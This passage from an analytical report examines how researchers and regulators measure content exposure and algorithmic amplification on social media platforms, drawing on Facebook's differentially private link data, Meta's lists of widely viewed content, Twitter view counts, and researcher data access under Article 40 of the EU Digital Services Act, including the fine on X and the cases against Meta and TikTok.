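The random numbers come from a normal distribution with an average of zero, so some published counts are negative. Researchers have to leave them negative, because replacing them with zero would remove some of the downward errors but none of the upward ones, making totals too high.

The noise matters most for small audiences. In the earlier example of a platform with 100 million users, item A reached 10 million people and item B reached 20,000. Suppose both are links and the noise in each published count has a standard deviation of 2,000 people. If the platform publishes a single total for B, it will usually fall between about 16,000 and 24,000.

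Facebook published much finer counts. Its American data have 126 counts per link each month, one for each combination of seven age groups, three genders and six political groups, including the groups for missing information. Each count has its own noise with a standard deviation of 2,000, so the error in their sum has a standard deviation of 2,000 × √126, or about 22,000, which is more than B's whole audience.

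| | True audience | 95% margin, one published total | 95% margin, sum of 126 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 10 million | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Item B | 20,000 | 20% | 220% |
| 1,000 items like B | 20 million | 0.6% | 7% |

The errors partly cancel out across many links, so the data remain useful for measuring categories. Fraxanet and colleagues kept only the 2,629 most-viewed websites, about 1% of the total, because the noise left little usable information about the rest. Those sites received more than 77% of all link views.

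A breakdown by age group alone would work better for B. Each link would have seven counts, and their sum would be accurate to within about 10,000 people. Even with the noise, an auditor could easily tell whether B had 20,000 teenage viewers or only the 200 expected from a cross-section of users. Facebook's age groups start at 18, so an auditor could not determine this from its data.

The noise also produces false alarms when an auditor searches for suspicious items. Among a million links with no teenage viewers, about 23,000 would appear to have more than 4,000. Probably none would appear to have 20,000, so the auditor could find B this way but not a link that 3,000 teenagers saw.

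Ordinary statistical methods can also give wrong results, because random errors can make a real relationship between two variables appear weaker or even reversed. Evans and King (2023) explain this problem in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* and offer corrections that require only knowing how much noise Facebook added.

### The threshold of 100 public shares

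A link entered the data set only if at least about 100 people had shared it publicly. Facebook added a little noise to this count too, so nobody could tell whether a link near the threshold had 99 shares or 101. The threshold was meant to exclude links to family photo albums, personal payment pages and the like, which noise in the audience figures would not hide. According to Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, the academics accepted the threshold and the noise to comply with Facebook's interpretation of privacy law.

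The threshold distorted even basic results. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the data set with a panel of American computer users run by the research company Nielsen. They drew 1,000 links that panel members had clicked on Facebook in December 2018 and checked how many were in Facebook's data:

| | Share of panel's clicks | Found in Facebook's data | Share of panel's clicks, found links only | Share of clicks in Facebook's data |
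|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites | 2.5% | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Other news sites | 24% | 50% | 39% | 38% |
| Everything else | 74% | 23% | 55% | 52% |

Fake news made up four times as large a share of clicks in Facebook's data as in the panel's. The third column shows that the threshold largely explains this difference. People share fake news publicly more often than shopping pages or games, so the threshold removed few fake news links and most of the others. When the links missing from Facebook's data are also dropped from the panel's, the two sets of figures are close. The 2.5% is based on only about 25 clicks, so the fourfold difference is approximate.

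B would be in the data set only if at least one viewer in 200 had shared it publicly. An alarming video might be shared that often, but a targeted advertisement probably would not. Allen and colleagues give the example of micro-targeted fundraising advertisements, which people click but rarely share. They found that lowering the threshold might not help much, because most of the distortion came from links with no public shares. They suggest removing the threshold and relying on noise, or naming only the website for links that few people share.

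### Missing users and the vaccine study

In September 2021, researchers learned that the data set had left out American users for whom Facebook had no estimate of political leaning. These users accounted for more than half of the American engagement. Fraxanet and colleagues say that Facebook reportedly corrected the data, but academics had already been using them.

The comparison by Allen and colleagues appeared two months before the error came to light. People with no political score probably click on less political news, so their absence may explain why fake news had a 10% share in Facebook's data and only 7% among the matched links. The error is less likely to affect the finding about the threshold, which depends on which links were in the data set and not on how many people clicked them.

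*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, 2024) uses viewer totals for each link to estimate the overall effect of vaccine stories. The researchers ran experiments to measure how vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated, then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links. They multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of people who had seen it on Facebook in early 2021.

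Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per viewer, but they received only 0.3% of the views of vaccine-related links. Other stories that raised doubts about vaccines reached far more people, and their estimated total effect was 46 times as large. One of the most widely seen was an accurate Chicago Tribune report about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. These estimates are of effects on people's intention to get vaccinated, not on whether they did. Counting only false links would have missed the accurate stories, and ignoring audience size would have overestimated the importance of the false ones.

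### Meta's lists of widely viewed content

Since 2021, Meta has published quarterly reports listing the 20 posts, links, pages and websites that reached the most Facebook users in the United States. In the report for the third quarter of 2021, Meta described the top posts as "only a small fraction" of all views in the news feed. In a hypothetical case, if Facebook had 220 million American users who each saw 100 items a day, their views would total about 2 trillion in a quarter. Twenty posts with 50 million views each would account for 0.05% of that total.

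The lists rank items by reach, so they don't show how often people saw each one. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) counted impressions in the feeds of 1,315 Americans who had installed its recording software. The conservative site The Daily Wire ranked 144th by number of viewers but ninth by impressions, because the people who saw its links saw them repeatedly. Meta replied that its report was meant to show what the most people had seen.

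B could not appear in such a list, because the twentieth website in the same report had 80.9 million viewers, about 4,000 times as many as B.

### Checking a total against a panel

A platform could publish wrong totals, by mistake or on purpose. An auditor can check the larger ones with a random panel. If the platform reports that a share p of its users saw an item, a panel of n people should contain about np viewers. The usual measure of how far the panel's count x is from that number is

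z = (x − np) / √(np(1 − p))

If the reported share is 10%, a panel of 1,000 should contain about 100 viewers, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A count of 110 could easily occur by chance, but a count of 150 would be 5.3 standard deviations too high and would almost never happen by chance.

This test could have revealed the missing users in Facebook's link data. If those users made up half the audience of a link that 10% of Americans had seen, the link would have appeared in the data as seen by only 5%. The auditor would then expect 50 viewers on the panel and find about 100, a gap of seven standard deviations.

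For B, the expected number is 0.2. Finding three viewers in the panel would be suspicious only if the auditor had chosen B beforehand. The chance of that for B is about one in 900, but among thousands of small items, a few will have three viewers by luck. The panel would not help detect an understated audience for B, because the most likely count is zero whether or not the platform's figure is accurate. The auditor can instead add up many small items. If the platform halved its figures for the thousand dieting items, the auditor would expect 100 sightings and find about 200.

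The Markup's panel allows a real version of this test. The table compares the share of Facebook's American users who saw each website's links, according to Meta, with the share of the panel who did:

| Website | Meta's figure | Panel | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 60% | 62% | +1.6 |
| YouTube | 84% | 90% | +6.5 |
| CNN | 38% | 50% | +9.3 |
| Linktree | 47% | 30% | −12.6 |
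| PayPal | 37% | 10% | −20.3 |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but they are not good evidence that Meta's figures were wrong. The Markup's software recorded only public posts, and The Markup believes that people mostly shared PayPal links in private ones. The software also saved only about 40 posts at a time, two or three times a day. Both limitations make the panel's figures too low. Its figure for CNN is too high, probably because the panel members were more interested in news than the average user.

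The Markup found a correlation of 0.41 between its panel's ranking and Meta's, and concluded that the panel matched Meta's data well. But a correlation between rankings cannot reveal errors that affect every item equally, and it would have been the same if Meta had halved all its figures. A proper test needs a randomly chosen panel and software that counts the same posts by the same rule as the platform.

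### What view counts on X can show about promotion

In January 2023, Twitter was the only platform whose API gave researchers the number of impressions for each post. For *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, Corsi (2023) used the API to collect about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change over two weeks. He selected the 87,769 that linked to news and other websites rated as low-credibility and the 187,643 that linked to those rated as high-credibility.

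To allow for differences in popularity, Corsi sorted the tweets into four groups by the author's follower count and four by engagement, making 16 combinations. He then drew 1,000 pairs of random samples, each with one sample of low-credibility tweets and one of high-credibility tweets, balanced across those combinations. Low-credibility tweets about COVID-19 averaged 19.2% more impressions than high-credibility ones, and those about climate change averaged 95.8% more.

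Most of the difference came from tweets that had the most engagement and were posted by the accounts with the most followers. Those accounts can still have very different numbers of followers, so these tweets were matched the least closely.

Matching on engagement creates a more serious problem. Suppose two tweets have 100 likes each. One viewer in 100 liked the first and one in 200 liked the second, so the first has 10,000 impressions and the second 20,000. The second would look twice as promoted, even if it were only less popular with the people who saw it. If readers like low-credibility tweets less often, Corsi's method would find amplification even if the algorithm ignored credibility. His results show that low-credibility tweets had more impressions for a given level of engagement, which differs from an amplification ratio measured against a chronological feed.

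A sudden change in one account's totals can be better evidence. On 9 February 2023, Elon Musk announced changes to Twitter's algorithm, and within days users complained that his posts filled their feeds. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, compared his impressions with their level in the first week of the month. Between 13 and 16 February, the average over seven consecutive tweets rose to four standard deviations above that level. President Joe Biden's tweets, used for comparison, had no such rise.

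The share of viewers who liked Musk's tweets stayed about the same. Gravino and colleagues argue that this rules out his tweets having become more engaging. That goes a little too far, because news about Musk could have brought more people to his profile who liked his tweets at the usual rate. Google searches for him also peaked during those days, although the extra exposure on Twitter may have caused some of those searches.

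Still, the timing, the announcement and the comparison with Biden make a change in the algorithm the most likely explanation. Feeds collected from 376 Americans that month also support this, since Musk appeared in nearly twice as many ranked feeds as chronological ones. Musk denied the press reports about what had happened. The totals can't show how the algorithm changed or how many of the extra impressions came from recommendations.

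### The request for the 1,000 most-viewed posts

On 3 October 2025, Mozilla Foundation, AlgorithmWatch and other European groups used the DSA's rules on access to public data to ask Meta, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and X for the 1,000 most-viewed public posts in each EU country. AlgorithmWatch's *Reality check and a special present* (2025) says the groups wanted a new list every day so that they could quickly spot posts with the greatest potential impact. They hoped to detect election interference, health scams and trends that harm children.

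By 7 November, Meta, YouTube, LinkedIn and X had declined the request and TikTok was still considering it, according to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2025), which had joined the request. TikTok later declined too. Mozilla Foundation's *Tell YouTube, TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and X*, a petition asking for public support for the request, lists the refusals but not the companies' reasons. AlgorithmWatch had said in advance that the groups were prepared to challenge any refusal.

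Privacy would be a weak reason for refusing, because the posts are public and many people have already seen them. Producing such lists cannot be very difficult either, since Meta already publishes similar ones for the United States. A company might more reasonably worry that a daily list of viral posts would draw even more attention to harmful ones. It could avoid this by giving the list only to researchers or by delaying publication for a few days.

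The petition somewhat overstates what the lists would cover. It cites the finding that about 4% of YouTube videos have 94% of the views, but 4% of YouTube is hundreds of millions of videos, and a thousand posts per country would be a tiny part of that. The lists also could not show which posts the algorithms "amplify most", as the petition puts it, because a post can have a huge audience without help from an algorithm. They would still show researchers what large numbers of people were seeing, while there was time to respond.

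### Where to set the threshold

Other proposals call for publishing all posts above a certain audience size. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), written by a group of researchers, journalists and former platform employees, proposes including every public post with more than 10,000 views or more than 1,000 likes, comments and other reactions. For small countries and languages, where few posts reach those numbers, it adds the top 2% of posts each week. It also covers public posts by governments, politicians, well-known people and businesses.

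The threshold of 10,000 views would leave out most posts but few views. About 900 American TikTok users gave The Washington Post their viewing histories, and videos with more than 10,000 views made up 91.4% of what they saw. The view counts date from weeks or months later, so some videos may have had far fewer views when the users saw them.

In the United States, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have let regulators define "highly disseminated" content, but only among items that at least 10,000 different people had seen. A 2021 proposal from the Integrity Institute instead called for platforms to release at least the 10,000 most-viewed public posts every week.

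If B is a public post that 20,000 people on a large platform saw, these rules lead to very different results:

| Release or proposal | What it includes | Is B included? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's link data | Links with about 100 public shares | Only if B is a link and one viewer in 200 shared it |
| Meta's widely viewed content | Top 20 per quarter | No |
| Request to five platforms | Top 1,000 per EU country | Only if its audience is in a very small country |
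| Integrity Institute | Top 10,000 per week | Almost certainly not |
| Knight-Georgetown Institute | More than 10,000 views | Yes |
| US bill | At least 10,000 viewers, as a minimum | Yes, unless regulators set a higher limit |

The significance of an item's view count depends heavily on the country's population. Malta has about 540,000 people, so an item that 20,000 of them saw would have reached nearly 4% of the population and could well be among the top 1,000. The same audience would be insignificant in Germany.

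Some existing tools set the limit by the account's followers rather than by the post's audience. Meta's current research tool, the Meta Content Library, lets researchers download posts from public Facebook pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers. Such a rule would miss B if a small page posted it, even though a recommender system can give an unknown account a large audience.

An item with 5,000 viewers would usually fall below every limit in the table, but an auditor might be looking for just such an item. If it gave 5,000 voters the wrong polling date, it could change a close local election. The same limits also protect people who post for a few friends. The Knight-Georgetown Institute chose a limit of 10,000 partly because people whose posts spread that far can reasonably expect them to be public.

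The conflict is smaller than it looks because a threshold mainly protects the person who posted the item, while noise protects those who saw it. A count of 5,000 with some noise reveals almost nothing about any individual viewer. To protect posters, the platform could count only showings to people who don't follow the account and didn't search for the post. A threshold of 1,000 such showings would exclude a birthday video for 30 relatives, whose count would be near zero, but include a video that the algorithm had recommended to 5,000 strangers. Some private people's posts would still get through, so a threshold this low would be safer for data shared with approved researchers than for a public list.

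### Copies, variants and content made for one viewer

All these limits depend on the platform knowing what counts as one item. Someone who wants to stay under a threshold of 10,000 views could upload B as 20 slightly different videos with 1,000 viewers each. None would appear in any list, but the message would reach just as many people. Ordinary users also repost each other's videos with new captions or music, without trying to hide anything.

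Facebook dealt with a simple version of this problem by merging web addresses that led to the same page. Videos are harder to group. A strict rule treats a cropped copy as a new item, while a loose one may combine a dangerous dieting video with a doctor's criticism that includes clips from it. Anyone publishing totals would also need to publish the grouping rule and, ideally, give figures for both individual posts and groups.

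Generative AI could take this much further by making a different version of B for each of its 20,000 viewers, with the viewer's town in the text or a narrator of the same age. A complete list of totals would then contain 20,000 entries with a count of one, and the counts would not distinguish them from home videos that only one person had watched. A panel of 1,000 would still have an 18% chance of recording one of the versions, but the auditor could not tell from that one video that thousands of others existed.

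Random samples of impressions would still show how common extreme dieting videos were, regardless of whether everyone saw the same video or each person saw a different one. But the auditor would lose the ability to follow a particular item.

Platforms could instead publish totals for whatever the versions have in common, such as the account, the advertiser, or the template and instructions an AI system used to make them. For B, the entry might show one set of instructions, 20,000 versions and 20,000 viewers, with a breakdown by age. This would also protect privacy better than publishing the videos, because a video made for one person may contain details about them. It would work when the platform's own tools generate the content, since the platform then has the instructions. If someone makes the versions elsewhere and uploads them through thousands of accounts, the platform would first have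 to discover that they belong together.

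## The EU's right of access to platform data and what it has delivered

The groups that asked for each country's 1,000 most-viewed posts relied on Article 40 of the DSA, which gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Paragraph 12 covers data that users can see on the platform and has applied since 2023. Paragraph 4 covers data that only the company can see, and researchers have been able to apply for it since late October 2025.

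### Public data and data for vetted researchers

Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the conditions. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They may use the data only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and minors. Both academics and staff of non-profit groups can qualify. The platform must give access without undue delay, and in real time if technically possible.

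Each EU country has a regulator, its Digital Services Coordinator, that decides whether researchers can get non-public data. The researcher must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves both the researcher and the project, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The detailed rules for this procedure are in a delegated act that the Commission adopted in July 2025.

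The DSA defines neither "data" nor "publicly accessible", and Article 40 does not mention impressions. Recital 98 gives impression and engagement figures for public pages, public groups and public figures as examples of public data. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own. The delegated act's examples of non-public data include records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and results of tests of new features. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, also counts personalised recommendation histories and internal documents among the data vetted researchers can request.

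Suppose an auditor is investigating item B, the dieting video that 20,000 of a platform's 100 million users saw. If B is a public post, the law seems to offer the following:

| Information about B | As public data | As non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Total views | Yes, if the platform displays them | Yes |
| Viewers by age | No | Yes |
| What else those viewers saw | No | Yes, with strong safeguards |
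| Viewers in a chronological comparison group | No | Only if the platform has such a group |

The last row matters because a platform can object that it does not have the data, and Article 40 does not require the platform to run an experiment for a researcher. An auditor could have asked Twitter for counts from its 1% chronological group, but could not make TikTok create such a group. The right of access is therefore more useful for measuring exposure than for measuring promotion.

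### An application, step by step

A researcher at a Dutch university might want to know whether TikTok shows extreme dieting videos mainly to teenagers. Because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide on her application for data. She would first have to consider whether public data is enough, according to the regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. It isn't, because public view counts don't include viewers' ages.

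She then looks at TikTok's data catalogue. Platforms are supposed to publish these lists of the data they hold, including data on the risks they have identified themselves. A catalogue need not be complete, and she can ask for data it leaves out. She uses the Commission's online portal to describe the data she wants, such as the number of impressions for each dieting video in the Netherlands over six months, by age group. She has to explain why the project needs that much data, how she will protect it and who is paying for the work. If she asks for personal data that could put people's rights at high risk, she also needs a formal data protection assessment.

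The researcher can apply to the Dutch regulator or directly to the Irish one. The Dutch regulator would forward the application with an initial assessment. The Irish regulator decides in either case, normally within 80 working days, and sets the conditions of access in its request to TikTok. TikTok might have to send her the files, or she might have to analyse them on a secure system without taking a copy. TikTok cannot restrict the software she uses or make her delete data unless the regulator's conditions allow it.

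TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing them would create serious risks for security or for confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that objects must propose an alternative, and the regulator rules within 15 days (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, *Seeing in the dark*, 2026). TikTok can also ask for mediation, but the regulator does not have to take part and keeps the final decision.

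### A rejected application and the number of requests

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a real application that went less smoothly. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team of three applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for data to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably return, and for non-public data such as posts users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines.

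On 19 February 2026 they learned that they had failed five of the seven criteria. The regulator was not satisfied with their evidence of vetted researcher status, their independence from commercial interests or their data security. It also wanted a better justification for the data and time periods they had requested, and a clearer account of what they would publish.

Part of the problem was that both researchers and regulators were new to the procedure, and that the team had submitted some documents in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. But two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot of the process, so academics without that experience are unlikely to find it easy. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure for the whole university, and to involve its lawyers and its data protection and security staff from the start. That would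 favour large universities, which are more likely to have such staff.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission did not say how many had been approved. It said that regulators were assessing the applications and that the roundtable was meant to help launch the first requests to platforms, which suggests that few or none had been sent by then. This is slow, but the procedure was less than seven months old and can take four months before a platform receives a request.

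### How much a researcher has to know in advance

Researchers must show that the data they request are "necessary and proportionate" for their project. Botero Arcila and colleagues argue that a strict reading of this test would defeat the law's purpose, because researchers often can't tell which data they need until they have seen how the platform behaves. Requests for posts that match a keyword only work if researchers already know what to look for, and they miss relevant posts whose creators avoided obvious words. Botero Arcila and colleagues want access to system-level data, which describe the platform as a whole. They add that most research on social media comes from the United States, so European researchers have even less to go on.

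A data request can cover a whole platform without revealing much about anyone. Impression totals for every public video would contain very little about any single viewer, whereas a million complete viewing histories would reveal far more while covering only a fraction of the platform. The proportionality test is meant to address the objection that broad requests expose more people, so regulators could reasonably approve the totals much more readily than the histories.

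The draft delegated act would have required platforms to provide an overview of their data inventory. Botero Arcila and colleagues regret that the final act dropped this duty. The Commission's guidance does describe similar catalogues, but platforms can leave data out of them, so they are an imperfect guide to what data exists.

The meaning of "publicly accessible" is also disputed. Platforms have largely decided for themselves which posts count. Meta has left out accounts with few followers, and TikTok leaves out posts by users under 18. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, instead count any public post that a platform shows to users, plus all the data it sends to the user's device with that post, including data that never appears on the screen. A platform could reply that Article 40 covers only data accessible in its "online interface", and that a hidden code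 is not accessible there. The argument for including public posts from small accounts is much stronger, since the platform has already shown them to strangers.

### What the research APIs left out

Bekavac and Mayer tested how much of what users see is also available to researchers. They ran a test account on Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, before and during the US election, and another on TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German election. Both accounts interacted mainly with political content. A program saved more than 4,000 posts as the platforms delivered them. Between March and June 2025, they looked for the same posts in TikTok's Research API and the Meta Content Library.

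Researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For the posts they could retrieve, they estimated that 17% of the metadata was available to researchers on TikTok and 42% on Instagram. Metadata is information attached to a post, such as its date, view count and warning labels.

The Instagram result comes mainly from a rule that Meta has since changed. For much of the study, researchers had full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Bekavac and Mayer calculated how much of the test account's feed each version of the rule would exclude:

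| Minimum followers | Introduced | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before the study | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

This rule would now lose about one post in 40, down from one in two. Almost half the posts that Instagram recommended to this account came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, so a creator's follower count is a poor guide to whether the algorithm will promote a post.

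On TikTok, posts that had disappeared could explain most of the gap. When the researchers checked on 4 March 2025, only 77% of the posts were still online. Creators or moderators had deleted 11%, and the rest were unavailable for other reasons, such as a switch to a private account. The API returned 75%, close to the 77% still online, so it may have returned nearly every post that was still public. The researchers could not confirm this because the API does not show why a post is missing.

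An auditor loses the evidence whether TikTok removes a post or its creator takes it down. Between a third and two-fifths of the missing posts had already passed 100,000 plays. Only 54% of political posts were still online on 4 March, compared with 79% of the others. Those percentages imply that political posts made up only about a tenth of the sample, so the 54% is less certain than the overall figure. The researchers don't know how many of the missing political posts TikTok removed and how many their creators took down.

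The widely quoted figure that TikTok's Research API omits 83% of metadata comes from an earlier comparison by other researchers, who counted 32 fields in the API and 186 on TikTok's website in July 2023. For Instagram, Bekavac and Mayer compared the fields for a single post and found 100 in Meta's API and 236 in the data sent to the browser. Counting fields gives a trivial technical setting the same weight as a warning label, so neither comparison measures how much useful information is missing.

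Some of the missing fields could be very useful to an auditor. Neither company explains them, so Bekavac and Mayer had to infer their meaning from their names, which suggest that they record fact-checks, content warnings, signs of AI-generated material and limits on sharing. If a field shows that Instagram restricted a post, an auditor can distinguish the platform's intervention from a lack of user interest.

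Neither API included Stories or live broadcasts, which usually disappear before the companies add new material to their research tools. New TikTok videos can take 48 hours to appear, and posts from new accounts on Meta's platforms can take up to four days. View counts in TikTok's API can be up to ten days out of date. A false claim that spreads on the weekend of an election could therefore be gone before a researcher can retrieve it.

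Search limits cause further problems. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and its library uses different identifiers from the public site, so a researcher can't look up a post directly by its web address. Looking up the 200,000 impressions that a panel of 1,000 participants records in a day would take almost four years if each needed its own query. TikTok allows 1,000 requests a day with up to 100 records each, so the same job would take two days if every request could cover 100 videos.

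Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. This protects people who have changed their minds about a post, but it prevents others from checking a published result against the original data.

Bekavac and Mayer propose that the EU amend Article 40 so that research access includes all recommended posts, even those removed later, with full metadata and workable quotas. They also want explicit permission for researchers to collect public data themselves. Their proposal on removed posts conflicts with users' reasonable wish to delete their posts, though keeping only a view count and a topic label would reduce the conflict.

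### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision by subpoena and published it with redactions in January 2026. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's findings. For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7%. The company mentioned only three employees working on applications, all part-time. It sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but gave them two weeks to answer its questions.

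X had also interpreted the law narrowly. It rejected researchers outside the EU, and it wanted projects to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. A study of interference in elections around the world could fail that test even if some of the elections were in Europe. The Commission disagreed, because global comparisons can help researchers understand risks in the EU. It also found that researchers don't need an institutional affiliation to get public data, and that charging them for access unlawfully restricts research.

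The decision may matter most for scraping, the automated copying of public pages. The Commission found that X's contractual ban on scraping contradicts Article 40(12) when it applies to eligible researchers. These researchers do not need permission in advance, although X might block them until they show that they qualify. The finding partly supports Solarova and colleagues, who relied on the same provision when they broke TikTok's terms of service. It does not settle whether researchers may use fictitious accounts to see personalised feeds, and EU courts could still reject the Commission's interpretation.

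On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). The plan also covers the data access failures (Bekavac and Palmieri, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, 2026). The decision had required X to provide free API access, allow requests for larger quotas and stop banning scraping by eligible researchers. X has until mid-January 2027, so it is too early to judge the result.

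### The cases against Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, DW reported. The Commission objected to burdensome procedures and to tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (*Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*).

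Over a year later, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) still described the finding on TikTok's data access as preliminary and reported that proceedings against Meta were continuing. The DSA sets no deadline for such cases. Meta lowered its follower threshold to 100 17 days after the October announcement, possibly in response to pressure, though it could have planned the change earlier.

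In November 2026 the European Commission went beyond data access and challenged what TikTok's algorithm recommends. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which a user who interacts with videos about sadness or body image receives more and more of them. According to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026), officials studied internal documents and about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they thought the harm came from repetition. They concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

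The officials said they had enough evidence without access to the exact algorithm. That is plausible, because test accounts can show whether a feed responds to a user's behaviour. But the strength of the evidence can't be judged from the number of videos, since one person could get through 20,000 in 67 to 100 hours at the pace of Bekavac and Mayer's test accounts. The result would be far more convincing if the videos came from many accounts and a comparison group than from a few accounts. Officials have kept their testing methods secret so that platforms can't design around them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking the work.

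TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and respond. It called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

TikTok's risk report offers little evidence of how well its safeguards work. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending too many similar videos in a row. The report doesn't state how much repetition the models allow. To support its claim that the remaining risk is "Medium", TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works.

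TikTok may have better evidence. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, the company had kept a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing their feeds with other users' feeds could show how much the changes reduced repetition, much as comparisons with Twitter's chronological group showed what ranking added. A vetted researcher could request non-public results of this kind, if TikTok still has them.

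### What the yearly audits test

Under Article 37 of the DSA, every very large platform must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its obligations under the law and gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Several of the obligations concern recommender systems:

- The platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender systems and any options users have to change them.
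- It must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling.
- It must assess how its recommender systems contribute to systemic risks, and take effective measures against those risks.

Some of these are easy to test. An auditor can switch off profiling and check whether personal data still affect the feed, or compare the public explanation with internal documents. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, so the auditor can see much more than an academic with a research API.

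The law does not require the auditor to calculate an amplification ratio, count the impressions of individual items or test whether a feed favours a political party. A platform could pass every check on its explanations and settings while promoting one party's posts twice as much as another's. The auditor might question this disparity when reviewing the assessment of election risks, but only if the platform or the auditor had looked for it.

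Because the measures must be effective, a demanding auditor can test whether they work. For example, the auditor could ask TikTok how often users receive five similar videos in a row with its dispersion models on and off. A less demanding auditor could just confirm that the models exist and run as TikTok's documents describe. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient, although the DSA limits this conflict of interest by restricting other business between them. Platforms can remove confidential information from the published reports, so outsiders may not learn exactly what the auditor tested.

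### Privacy, trade secrets and the burden on platforms

Platforms have good reason to worry about privacy. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used an app to collect data on millions of Facebook users and passed the data to a political consultancy. According to Slaughter and May, TikTok responded to the preliminary findings of October 2025 by arguing that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in conflict with the GDPR, and it called on regulators to clarify how to reconcile the two.

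It makes sense to keep viewing histories on a secure system that only approved researchers can use. View totals don't need this protection, except perhaps when they are broken down into groups of only a few viewers. X also cited data protection when it turned away researchers outside the EU. The Commission replied that the law doesn't require researchers to be in the EU, and that X is responsible for ensuring that any transfer of data abroad complies with the GDPR.

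Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold data. Under Recital 97 of the DSA, a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that a research project needs. Those interests can justify stricter conditions, such as a secure system or a confidentiality agreement. An auditor who wants to know how many teenagers saw B needs no access to the ranking model, and a competitor could learn almost nothing about the model from the count. A request for the model's trained parameters would be much harder to justify.

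Forty-nine applications, spread across all the largest platforms and search engines, is a small number for companies of their size, though platforms can also argue that each request takes time because staff must find the data, document them and remove information that could identify people. The burden on regulators may be a bigger problem, because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland and a single authority has to decide on most of the applications. Allowing scraping would spare both platforms and regulators some of this work, but it cannot replace requests for non-public data.

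Security concerns are harder to assess from outside. If a platform detects fake accounts by their behaviour, publishing the details could help people evade detection. That is a reason to restrict who sees those details, but it has little bearing on a list of view counts.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations requiring platforms to give researchers information about online safety, but it does not itself give them access to any data. In July 2025 the communications regulator, Ofcom, set out three options: clarifying the existing law, placing new duties on platforms, or creating an independent intermediary to manage access. An intermediary could do some of the vetting that national regulators do in the EU.

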